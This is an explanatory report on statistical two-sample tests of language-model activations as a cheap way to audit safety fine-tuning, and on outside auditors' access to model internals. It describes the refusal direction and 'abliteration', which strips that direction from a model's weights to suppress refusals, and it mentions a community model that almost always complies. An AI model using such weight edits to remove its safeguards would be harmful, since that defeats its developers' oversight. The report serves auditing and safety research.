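# Can two-sample tests on internal activations audit safety fine-tuning?

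## What would it mean to audit safety fine-tuning through a model's activations?

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Medical researchers use such tests to compare treated and untreated patients. Some AI safety researchers want to make the same kind of comparison inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give a model harmful and harmless requests, record its activations (the numbers it computes while reading each request), and test whether the two sets differ. They hope to learn something this way about safety fine-tuning, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write a reply.

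### From prompt to activations

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the current position's vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token question produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers.

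Nobody tests all of that at once. The usual choice is the last token, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt. In "How do I build an explosive device at home?", the activation at "build" can't reflect "explosive", which comes later. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) uses the final token at a single layer between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the last token, just before the model would begin its reply, but averages over groups of layers. Both methods need one forward pass (one run through the layers) per reading, whereas generating a written reply normally takes one pass per token.

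Safety fine-tuning comes late in a model's training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model will continue instructions for making a bomb about as readily as a cake recipe. Safety fine-tuning then trains it on example conversations in which the model refuses dangerous requests, and often also rewards it for replies that raters prefer. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, so the same prompt produces different activations before and after fine-tuning.

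Fine-tuning might teach the model to represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Or the base model might already have learned that distinction in pretraining, and fine-tuning might only connect it to refusal. In the second case, an activation test could find a large difference between harmful and harmless requests that safety fine-tuning did little to create.

Much of the interest in this comparison goes back to Andy Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 subtracted a model's mean activation on harmless prompts from its mean activation on harmful ones. When they removed the resulting direction from the model's activations, the model refused far less often. Researchers now call it the refusal direction. Others used this finding to develop "abliteration", which permanently removes the direction from the model's weights. Messenger cites a count of 8,608 repositories of safety-modified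 models, including abliterated ones, on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The 2024 result is stronger evidence than a two-sample test can provide, because Arditi and colleagues intervened on the model and saw its behaviour change, while a two-sample test only observes the model.

### Red-teaming and the wish for something cheaper

Red-teaming tests a model's behaviour by sending it harmful or adversarial requests and judging its replies. Lin and colleagues break it into three stages: someone constructs an attack prompt, the model answers, and a person or a second model judges whether the attack worked. The usual summary is a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests the model carries out.

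Testing a model's responses takes more compute with every token the model generates, and attackers keep inventing prompts that the last round of tests did not include. Messenger points out that a developer can also train a model to refuse the prompts in a well-known benchmark while it still complies with new ones. Lin and colleagues add that a refusal may come from brittle pattern matching, which auditors cannot detect from the text of the refusal.

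Activation checks are most useful for saving time and computation in large red-teaming campaigns, where thousands of attacks are repeated for each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in its training). Lin and colleagues report that their method reproduces the trends of large red-teaming runs, across more than 40 models, with under 1% of the tokens and running time. For smaller tests, the saving is too small to justify a new statistical method. Messenger reports that an activation scan takes 10 to 40 seconds per model, while sending the same model 20 harmful requests takes two or three minutes. Even in large campaigns, the activation check is a supplement to red-teaming, because activations are at best a proxy for the worrying behaviour that red-teaming observes directly.

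### The null hypothesis

Messenger's scanner measures how far apart the two groups of activations are and compares that distance with fixed cut-offs. N-GLARE compares distributions of angles along the paths that activations trace. Neither tool is a two-sample test in the strict sense, which would make the same sort of comparison with known error rates.

An auditor chooses a model, a layer and a token position, then draws harmful prompts from one source and harmless prompts from another and records one activation for each prompt. The activations on harmful prompts follow a distribution P, and those on harmless prompts follow a distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and the alternative is that they differ in any way, whether in average, spread or shape. The test reduces the two samples to one number, for instance by comparing distances between activations or by training a classifier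 to tell the groups apart. It rejects the null hypothesis when that number is larger than chance would plausibly produce.

The model computes essentially the same activation each time it gets the same prompt, so the randomness comes from how the prompts are drawn. P and Q therefore describe a model together with two sources of prompts, and a result from one collection of prompts may not hold for another. Messenger compares "How do I build an explosive device at home?" with "How do I build a birdhouse at home?". An auditor who compared bomb questions with requests for poems would be testing a different hypothesis on the same model.

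Suppose the auditor reduces each activation to a single score and tries five harmful prompts and five harmless ones. The harmful prompts score 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6, and the harmless ones score 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The means are 5 and 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 1, so the means are 3 standard deviations apart. This distance is the effect size, which measures how big the difference is regardless of the number of prompts. This report calls the effect size between two groups of activations their separation.

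The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. A permutation test finds it by shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless". Ten scores can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. Only two of those splits, the real one and the same one with the labels swapped, put the means 3 or more apart, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

An auditor who rejects whenever the p-value is at or below 0.05 accepts a false-positive rate of up to 5%, the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size. If the true separation is 0.5 instead of 3 and scores follow a bell curve, a standard t-test has only about 11% power with five prompts per side and needs 64 per side to reach 80%. Those figures are for a single score, and real activations have thousands of coordinates.

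A p-value from such a test is a poor criterion on its own for passing an audit. A rejection counts in the model's favor here, unlike in most safety testing, because the hope is that a well-trained model separates harmful from harmless requests. A false positive therefore passes a model that doesn't distinguish them, while low power can fail a model that does. Failing to reject doesn't establish that P = Q, since the auditor may have used too few prompts. An auditor who wants a rejection can usually get one by adding prompts, because with enough data the test will detect trivial differences, such as harmful prompts being two words longer on average.

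### Three claims that a rejection might seem to support

Suppose the test rejects. An auditor could be tempted to report any of the following:

1. The activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Safety fine-tuning produced the difference.
3. The model behaves safely.

The test can directly support only the claim that the activations differ. Even for that claim, auditors need to draw prompts independently from stated sources, and either choose the layer and position before seeing the results or correct for having tried several. The difference could be harmfulness, but it could also be topic, length, tone or a few alarming words.

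To credit safety fine-tuning with the difference, the auditor needs a comparison, such as running the same prompts through the model from before the fine-tuning to see whether the separation was smaller. If the test rejects both before and after, the auditor still needs to measure how much the difference changed. A public base model is an imperfect control because the chat version that a company releases has usually also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and either could change the activations. The cleanest experiment would compare two copies of a model whose training differed only in the refusals. Messenger starts from the premise that "safety training creates geometric separation between concept classes", but the study uses 14 models that companies and hobbyists had already released, and these differ in more than their safety training.

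Comparing activations cannot by itself establish that a model behaves safely. A model may represent a request as harmful and still carry it out. Messenger found that DarkIdol, a community-made variant of Llama, fits this description. Its separation was 5.45 standard deviations, above the scanner's pass mark of 3.5, but its compliance rate was 97%. One such model is enough to show that a difference in activations does not guarantee safety, however strongly the two are correlated on average. To support a claim about behaviour, an auditor has to test the model's behaviour on requests similar to those it will receive in use.

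Conversely, safe behavior doesn't show that safety fine-tuning changed a model's activations. The model might be harmless because its developers kept dangerous material out of its training data.

### Who can look inside

Anyone with a suitable graphics processor can run the audit on an open-weight model, one whose weights are publicly available to download. Messenger's intended users include companies that download a model and want to know whether someone has tampered with it. The most capable American models are sold through chat windows and programming interfaces that return text but not activations. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to the activations, can run the test on those models.

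More outside auditors are due to assess AI companies' safety controls, but the terms of their access are unclear. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's safety controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place, agreed to hire that auditor by 31 December (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They set no deadline for finishing the audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

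The terms that these three articles describe do not entitle an auditor to a model's weights or activations. An auditor could meet the commitment, as worded, by reviewing documents and red-teaming the finished product. Access to the internals depends on each company's agreement with each evaluator.

Anthropic's language goes furthest. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive "employee-like access", which could plausibly include activations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI promises them model checkpoints, source code and training data as each evaluation requires, according to the terms quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*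 (2026). Only Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' inner workings, is explicitly assigned to analyse internals, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The safety lab Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

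The auditor's access matters a good deal in an activation audit. If a company ran the test itself on the auditor's prompts and handed over only the p-value, the auditor would have to trust that the result came from the model customers use. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners in September, asks evaluators to disclose the nature of their access along with their methods and findings. That disclosure would let readers know whether the auditor extracted the activations or received only a p-value.

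An auditor can use activations from a model's final checkpoint to test whether harmful and harmless prompts produce different distributions. To find out whether safety fine-tuning caused the difference, the auditor also needs the checkpoint from before that fine-tuning began. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

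## How do the three kinds of test work on activations?

Every two-sample test on activations starts from two tables of numbers, in which each row holds the activation for one prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, 500 harmful prompts fill a table of 500 rows and 4,096 columns, and 500 harmless prompts fill another. The auditor computes a single number from the two tables, called the test statistic, and then calibrates the test by finding a threshold that the statistic would rarely exceed by chance. According to *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025), kernel tests differ mainly in which statistic they use and how they set the threshold. The same is true of the other tests that auditors might use.

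### Energy distance

The energy distance needs the least machinery. Gábor Székely and Maria Rizzo introduced it in 2004, and another pair of statisticians arrived at it independently that year. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, write it as

D(P, Q) = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are the activations on two independently drawn harmful prompts, Y and Y′ are the activations on two independently drawn harmless ones, E is the average over such draws, and ‖X − Y‖ is the straight-line distance. If the two distributions are the same, a harmful and a harmless activation are on average as far apart as two activations from the same group, so D is zero. If the distributions differ in any way, D is positive, provided the average distances are finite.

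Suppose each activation were a single number, and two harmless prompts gave 0 and 1 while two harmful prompts gave 3 and 4. The four distances between a harmless and a harmful activation are 3, 4, 2 and 3, which average 3. The two activations within each group are 1 apart, but the usual estimate also counts each activation's zero distance to itself, so each within-group average is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The energy statistic is therefore 2 × 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5.

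With real activations, only the distance calculation changes, since it now runs over thousands of coordinates. A thousand activations form 499,500 pairs, and a laptop can compute their distances in seconds. A few coordinates with very large values can dominate every distance. An auditor can guard against this by rescaling each coordinate, but should compute the scale from both groups together, because scaling each group separately would erase some of the differences the test is meant to find.

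### Calibration by shuffling labels

To interpret a statistic of 5, the auditor needs to compare it with the values chance would give. The permutation test computes those values by relabelling the same four numbers. There are six ways to label two of them harmful and two harmless. The real labelling gives 5, and so does the same split with the labels swapped. The other four labellings, which split the numbers into {0, 3} and {1, 4} or into {0, 4} and {1, 3}, all give 1. Two of the six labellings reach the observed value, so p = 2/6, or about 0.33.

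Four points can't give a smaller p-value, however far apart the groups are, because swapping the two groups' labels never changes the energy statistic, so at least two labellings always share the highest value. Three prompts per group lower the smallest possible p-value to 2/20, which is still too large. Four per group give 2/70, or 0.029, the first value below 0.05, and five per group give 2/252, as in the earlier example.

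With 500 prompts per group the number of possible splits runs to 300 digits, so the auditor samples them. Rizzo and Székely (2010), in *DISCO analysis*, a paper that extends the energy distance to several groups, set out the usual recipe. The auditor draws R random shuffles, recomputes the statistic each time, counts the shuffles that match or beat the observed value, and takes

p = (1 + count)/(R + 1)

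The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so the p-value can never be zero. Rizzo and Székely cite a textbook's advice that 99 to 999 shuffles should be enough.

That advice suits a single test. An auditor who tests all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and applies the simplest correction, dividing the 0.05 threshold by 32, needs a p-value below 0.0016 at some layer. With 99 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so no layer could meet that threshold. With 999 shuffles it is 0.001, which is just low enough.

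Shuffling gives the right false-positive rate whatever distribution the activations have, which is useful because nobody knows that distribution. It requires independently drawn prompts, so fifty rewordings of one bomb question don't count as fifty independent draws.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distances with similarities. A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two points are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

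k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.

The mean embedding of a distribution is the function μ(t) that gives the average similarity between t and a random draw from the distribution. With a Gaussian kernel, one can picture it by placing a smooth bump on every harmful activation and averaging the bumps. The harmless activations have a mean embedding of their own, and MMD is the distance between the two functions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, the standard reference, measure that distance in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that the kernel generates. Its square comes down to three averages:

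MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

The signs are the reverse of those in the energy distance, because similarity is high where distance is low. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that its MMD is zero only if P = Q. Not all kernels are characteristic. Gretton and colleagues note that a polynomial kernel of degree two can't distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance but differently heavy tails.

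An auditor can estimate MMD² from samples in two ways. The biased estimate averages over all pairs within a group, including each activation paired with itself. Those self-pairs always score 1, which makes the estimate too high. The unbiased estimate leaves them out and is right on average, but it can be negative even though a squared distance cannot. The choice affects the reported size of the MMD but not the p-value from a permutation test with equal groups, because both estimates then rank the shuffles in the same order.

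The bandwidth σ matters much more. If σ is tiny, every activation resembles only itself, and if σ is huge, all activations look alike, so the kernel can't reveal a difference at either extreme. Gretton and colleagues use the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between points in the two samples combined. They describe it as a compromise and don't claim it is optimal. In the four-number example, the six distances are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, so σ is 2.5. The biased estimate of MMD² is then 0.93 and the unbiased estimate is 0.86.

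The median heuristic ignores the labels, so σ stays the same through every shuffle and the permutation test remains valid. If an auditor instead uses the labels to tune σ so that the harmful and harmless groups look as different as possible, testing on the same prompts will produce false positives. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard remedy, which is to choose the kernel on one set of data and run the test on another.

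MMD also comes with a diagnostic, the witness function:

f(t) = (average similarity of t to the harmful activations) − (average similarity of t to the harmless ones)

The witness function is positive where harmful activations are denser and negative where harmless ones are. In the example, it is about 0.58 at 4, zero at the midpoint 2, and −0.58 at 0. MMD's name includes "maximum" because, among all functions of limited size in the kernel's space, the witness function, suitably scaled, has the largest difference between its averages on the two groups. An auditor can evaluate it at every prompt's activation and read the prompts with the most extreme values. If the prompts with the largest positive values all begin "Write a tutorial on how to", the test may be detecting a style of phrasing.

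The simplest kernel is the dot product, k(x, y) = x · y. With this kernel, MMD is the distance between the two groups' mean activations, and the witness function scores each activation by its position along the line joining those means. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction of that line from models to suppress refusals. An MMD test with this kernel checks only whether the distance between the means is larger than expected by chance.

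An auditor can also calibrate MMD without shuffling. When the null hypothesis is true and the samples are large, the statistic behaves like an infinite weighted sum of squared bell-curve variables, but the weights depend on the unknown distribution, so no standard table gives the threshold. Gretton and colleagues derived a threshold that holds for any distribution. With a Gaussian kernel and 500 prompts per group, the biased estimate of MMD (the square root of the quantity above) has to exceed about 0.22. Chance alone would produce about 0.04 if most pairs of activations lay near the median distance apart, so the test loses most of its sensitivity with this threshold. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a test that runs hundreds of times faster than shuffling but loses a factor of about √2 in power. Few activation audits need the speed, because the auditor computes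 the similarities between 1,000 activations once, and each shuffle only adds them up again in different groups.

### Energy distance and MMD are the same kind of test

Statisticians developed the energy distance and machine-learning researchers developed MMD, and for some years nobody had worked out how the two were related. Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that the energy distance is exactly twice the squared MMD for a particular kernel:

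k(x, y) = ½ (‖x − z‖ + ‖y − z‖ − ‖x − y‖)

Here z is any fixed reference point, and its position doesn't affect the result. For the four numbers, with z at 0, the kernel k(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. Its average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25 over pairs from {0, 1}, (3 + 3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 3.25 over pairs from {3, 4}, and (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 over mixed pairs. So MMD² = 0.25 + 3.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 2.5, which is half the energy statistic of 5.

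The proof also works in the other direction, so every MMD is an energy distance under some measure of the distance between two points. For the Gaussian kernel, that measure is 2 − 2 exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which levels off at 2. Two activations ten bandwidths apart therefore count as almost the same distance apart as two that are five bandwidths apart. The ordinary energy distance uses Euclidean distance, which has no upper limit, so a few extreme activations affect it more.

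The energy test and the MMD test are two versions of one test, so if an audit gets significant results from both on the same activations from one set of prompts, those results are not two independent pieces of evidence.

Doubling every activation doubles the energy distance but leaves a Gaussian MMD with the median heuristic unchanged. The typical size of activations varies between layers and models, so a raw energy distance of 40 in one model and 20 in another is little evidence that the first model separates harmful from harmless requests better.

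### PERMANOVA

*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the published activation study that comes closest to a textbook two-sample test. It used permutational multivariate analysis of variance (PERMANOVA), a relative of the energy test, to compare activations on 500 harmful requests with activations on 500 benign instructions of matching length. Anderson (2001) devised PERMANOVA for ecologists comparing whole communities of species between sites.

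PERMANOVA splits the variation in the data into a part between groups and a part within them. SISMID's *Generalized multivariate analysis of variance* (2016), a lecture from a summer institute on the statistics of infectious disease, reproduces Anderson's recipe. For two groups of n points each, it goes as follows:

1. Square the distance between every pair of points, add up the squares, and divide by the total number of points, 2n. This is the total variation.
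2. Do the same for pairs within the same group only, but divide by n. This is the within-group variation.
3. Subtract the within-group variation from the total to get the between-group variation.
4. Divide the between-group variation by the within-group variation per degree of freedom, which for two groups is the within-group variation divided by 2n − 2. The result is called the pseudo-F.

In the four-number example the squared distances are 1, 9, 16, 4, 9 and 1. They add up to 40, so the total variation is 40/4 = 10. The two within-group squares give (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which leaves 9 between groups. The pseudo-F is 9/(1/2) = 18, and shuffling the labels supplies the p-value as before. Every statistic so far ranks the real split first, and every one gives p = 2/6:

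| Split, with its mirror image | Energy statistic | MMD², biased | MMD², unbiased | Pseudo-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 5 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 18 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 4} | 1 | 0.06 | −0.45 | 0.22 |
| {0, 4} and {1, 3} | 1 | 0.09 | −0.41 | 0 |

Rizzo and Székely studied energy distances in which each distance is raised to some power. For any power above 0 and below 2, the result is zero only when the distributions are identical. At a power of 2, it is zero whenever the means are equal, even if the distributions differ in other ways. PERMANOVA on straight-line distances uses a power of 2 because it squares them. With two groups, it gives the same permutation p-value as an MMD test with the dot-product kernel, since both depend only on the distance between the group means. Rizzo and Székely point out that methods like Anderson's therefore test a different hypothesis from theirs.

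Lee and colleagues ran PERMANOVA with 1,000 permutations and used the Benjamini–Hochberg method to correct for testing many layers of each model. This method limits the expected share of false positives among the layers where the test rejects. The difference stayed significant in all four of their main models, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. They had already measured the separation along directions chosen by another method, and the PERMANOVA result shows that the difference doesn't depend on that choice. The groups also stayed separate after they rescaled every activation to the same length, so the difference isn't only that harmful prompts produce larger activations.

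Their equal group sizes were sensible, because when one group is much larger, a difference in spread alone can push PERMANOVA's false-positive rate well away from 5%.

### Classifier tests and linear probes

The third kind of test trains a classifier to tell the groups apart and checks whether it succeeds on prompts it hasn't seen. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The auditor labels activations from harmless prompts 0 and those from harmful prompts 1, shuffles them together, and splits them into a training set and a test set. The auditor then trains the classifier on the training set and uses its accuracy on the test set as the statistic.

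If harmful and harmless activations have the same distribution, a classifier has a 1/2 chance of labeling each held-out prompt correctly. The number of correct labels among n held-out prompts then follows a binomial distribution, and the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

Suppose the classifier gets 60% of 200 held-out prompts right. The variance under the null hypothesis is 1/800, so the standard deviation is 0.0354. Accuracy is 0.10 above chance, which gives z = 0.10/0.0354 = 2.83 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.002 (about 0.003 by the exact binomial calculation). The auditor rejects the null hypothesis even though the classifier gets 80 of the 200 prompts wrong.

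Most readers will find the 60% accuracy in that example easier to interpret than an MMD² of 0.04, and it shows how weak a statistically significant difference can be. The auditor can also look at which prompts the classifier labelled most confidently, much as with the witness function.

Prompts used to train the classifier can't also be used to test it. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula for power, a test on 200 held-out prompts rejects about 89% of the time if the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, but only about 41% of the time if it is 55%. Moving prompts from the test set to the training set may produce a better classifier, but it leaves fewer prompts for testing it. Counting answers as right or wrong also discards information, because a barely correct answer counts as much as a confident one. Kübler and colleagues' test avoids this by learning a witness function on the training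 data and comparing the function's average values on the two held-out groups.

Chance accuracy is 50% only when the two groups are the same size. With 100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, a classifier that always answers "harmless" is right 75% of the time without having learned anything.

Interpretability researchers have for years used a very similar method, the linear probe. They train this simple classifier on a model's activations to find out whether it can predict some property of the input, such as its language or sentiment, from a given layer. The probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds the results, and compares the sum with a cut-off. A classifier two-sample test with a linear classifier is a linear probe for "harmful or harmless", with a p-value for its held-out accuracy.

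The classifier's accuracy must be measured on held-out data. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any 1,000 points, even if their labels are random, so a training accuracy of 100% is not evidence that the two samples come from different distributions.

Lee and colleagues trained such probes with logistic regression and five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the prompts serves once as the test set. Accuracy ranged from 90.4% for Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 95.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B. If the 1,000 predictions were independent, the lowest accuracy would be more than 25 standard deviations above chance. They aren't quite independent, since the five classifiers share most of their training data, but no reasonable correction would bring that figure near the threshold. Every model therefore passes, and the accuracies are more useful than the p-values for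 comparing them.

### Which differences each test can detect

All of these tests respond when the average harmful activation differs from the average harmless one. They part company when the averages agree.

If harmless activations lie at −1 and 1 and harmful ones at −3 and 3, both groups average 0, but the harmful ones are more spread out. PERMANOVA on straight-line distances can't detect this difference, because its pseudo-F is zero when the means are equal. The energy statistic is 2 × 3 − 3 − 1 = 2, so the energy test can detect the difference in spread given enough prompts, and so can MMD with a Gaussian kernel. A logistic-regression probe can't, because when it is trained on equal-sized groups with the same mean, its best fit gives every coordinate a weight of zero. A nearest-neighbour classifier or a small neural network could learn that activations far from zero are harmful.

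The two groups can also differ only in how their coordinates combine. If the harmful activations are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the harmless ones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each coordinate has the same distribution in both groups, and the groups differ only in whether the two coordinates have the same sign. PERMANOVA and logistic regression again find no difference. The energy statistic is about 1.2, and a small neural network can learn the pattern.

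So two groups can have different distributions even when a linear probe performs at chance or a PERMANOVA is non-significant. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that harmful and harmless prompts differ so much in their mean activations that any of these tests would detect the difference. The tests' limitations matter more for smaller differences, such as the one between two checkpoints of the same model.

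The guarantee that a test can detect every kind of difference also assumes unlimited data. Sejdinovic and colleagues compared the energy distance with a Gaussian-kernel MMD on artificial data. The two did about equally well when the groups differed in their means. When the groups differed in the variance of a single coordinate, the Gaussian kernel did much better, but its advantage shrank as they added dimensions, and eventually both tests did poorly. When the difference was a fine ripple in an otherwise bell-shaped distribution, raising distances to the power 1/3 made the test almost free of errors, while the standard energy distance and the Gaussian kernel did much worse. The power plays roughly the same role as the kernel's bandwidth. Small powers make the test more sensitive to fine detail, and powers closer to 2 make it more sensitive to a shift in the mean along one dimension.

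High dimension can also make the tests behave more alike. Distances between activations with thousands of coordinates can bunch together around their median. If they do, a Gaussian kernel with its bandwidth set by the median heuristic gives nearly every pair a similarity of about 0.61. Over such a narrow range of distances, the kernel is almost linear in squared distance, so the kernel test behaves much like PERMANOVA and in practice detects little beyond differences in means.

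Classifiers avoid some of this problem because they can learn which coordinates matter. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units to several kernel tests at telling apart machine-learning papers from different fields. With between 138 and 394 held-out papers, the network detected the difference every time in all five comparisons, while the standard MMD test detected it between 88% and 100% of the time. On photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, both detected the difference at least 99.5% of the time. Neither task used activations, so these results are only a reason to try a classifier.

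Gretton and colleagues give a construction showing that no choice of test removes the problem entirely. Suppose one source can produce any harmless prompt, while another is a fixed bank of 250,000 prompts drawn from that source. The distributions differ because the bank can't produce any prompt outside it. But an auditor who draws 500 prompts from the bank will see no repeats about 60% of the time, and those 500 prompts are then indistinguishable from 500 fresh ones. Any claim about a test's power at a given sample size therefore has to assume something about the kind of difference the auditor expects.

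The auditor should choose a test based on that assumption before looking at the results. If the concern is a shift in the mean, PERMANOVA or a linear probe is simple and adequate. If fine-tuning might have scattered harmful requests into several clusters, an energy test, a Gaussian MMD or a nonlinear classifier is better, though these also respond to irrelevant differences, such as one benchmark's prompts being more varied than another's. Running all of them and reporting the smallest p-value would push the false-positive rate above the nominal 5%.

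## How many prompts are needed when activations have thousands of dimensions?

An auditor who knows the direction in which the groups differ can detect a separation of one standard deviation with 13 prompts per group. An auditor who doesn't know it needs about 450 prompts per group to detect the same separation among 4,096 equally variable coordinates, and more than 3,000 if a single coordinate accounts for a tenth of the total variance. These figures assume a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.

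### Why an accurate estimate can go with a weak test

Gretton and colleagues proved a bound on MMD's estimation error that shrinks as 1/√n with n prompts per group and doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. The bound gave MMD a reputation for working well in high dimension, but Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argued that researchers had mistaken it for a guarantee of power. A test has to distinguish the true MMD from zero, and in high dimension the true MMD can be tiny.

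Suppose every coordinate is independent with variance 1, and the two groups' means are 1 apart along a single direction. With a bandwidth of about the size the median heuristic picks, Reddi and colleagues' approximation is

MMD² ≈ 1/(e(d + 2))

where d is the number of coordinates and e is 2.718. That gives 0.0036 in 100 dimensions and 0.00009 in 4,096. The values that chance produces get smaller too, but more slowly. Each time d quadruples, the true MMD² falls to about a quarter of its size while the typical chance value falls only to about half. The estimate therefore becomes more accurate in absolute terms as the test becomes weaker.

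A bandwidth that is too small makes MMD² far smaller. Typical distances in this example are about 90. If the auditor set the bandwidth to 8, MMD² would be below 10⁻²⁹ by the same paper's formula.

### Fair alternatives

In simulations, a test's power can rise, fall or stay level as dimension grows, depending on whether, and how fast, the simulated difference between the groups grows too. Suppose the harmless group is centred at the origin. Centring the harmful group at (1, 0, 0, …, 0) keeps the means 1 apart in any dimension, while centring it at (1, 1, 1, …, 1) puts them 64 apart in 4,096 dimensions. According to Reddi and colleagues, Gretton and colleagues used the growing distance in one paper, where power barely fell, and the fixed distance in another, where power fell fast, without justifying either choice.

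Reddi and colleagues proposed holding the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant as dimension grows, so that the problem gets neither easier nor harder in an information-theoretic sense. They called alternatives that meet this condition "fair". The KL divergence from one distribution to another is the average evidence, on a log scale, that one draw from the first provides against the second. For two bell curves with unit variance, it is half the squared distance between the means. It stays at 0.5 for the shift (1, 0, …, 0), but for (1, 1, …, 1) it reaches 2,048 in 4,096 dimensions.

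They then simulated three fair alternatives for MMD. In the first, two Gaussian distributions had different means. In the second, the test used a Laplace kernel, and the two distributions with different means were Laplace, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails than Gaussians. In the third, two Gaussians had the same mean, but one coordinate had variance 4 in one group and 1 in the other. Power fell as dimension increased in all three, at every bandwidth they tried.

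The median heuristic gave the most power for the Gaussians with different means, but bandwidths proportional to d or d² did better for the Laplace distributions. The derivation uses a Laplace kernel, which sums the absolute differences between coordinates, and this sum grows in proportion to d. The derivation also assumes that the median heuristic gives a bandwidth proportional to √d, which is much too small for such a kernel.

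Fairness in this sense is a convention for simulations. A wider language model might separate harmful from harmless requests more strongly, which would make the dimension matter less. An auditor works with one model, whose d is fixed, and has to choose n.

### A worked example in 4,096 dimensions

The simplest statistic to analyse is the unbiased estimate of the squared distance between the two means, which is MMD² with the dot-product kernel:

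U = (average of Xᵢ·Xⱼ) + (average of Yᵢ·Yⱼ) − 2 × (average of Xᵢ·Yⱼ)

The first two averages leave out each activation's product with itself. Suppose again that the d coordinates are independent with variance 1, and that the null hypothesis is true, with both means at zero. The dot product of two different activations then has mean 0 and variance d. Each within-group average covers about n²/2 distinct pairs, so its variance is about 2d/n². The cross-group average covers n² pairs, so its variance is d/n², and doubling the average raises that to 4d/n². The variance of U is therefore about 8d/n², and its standard deviation is about √(8d)/n. For d = 4,096, that is 181/n.

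If the means are really 1 apart, U averages 1. A test at the 5% level rejects when U is more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For 80% power, the average has to lie another 0.842 standard deviations above that threshold. So the auditor needs

2.487 × 181/n = 1, which gives n ≈ 450 per group

A real shift also adds some scatter to U. The fuller formula in Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, includes this scatter, which raises the number of prompts needed to 459.

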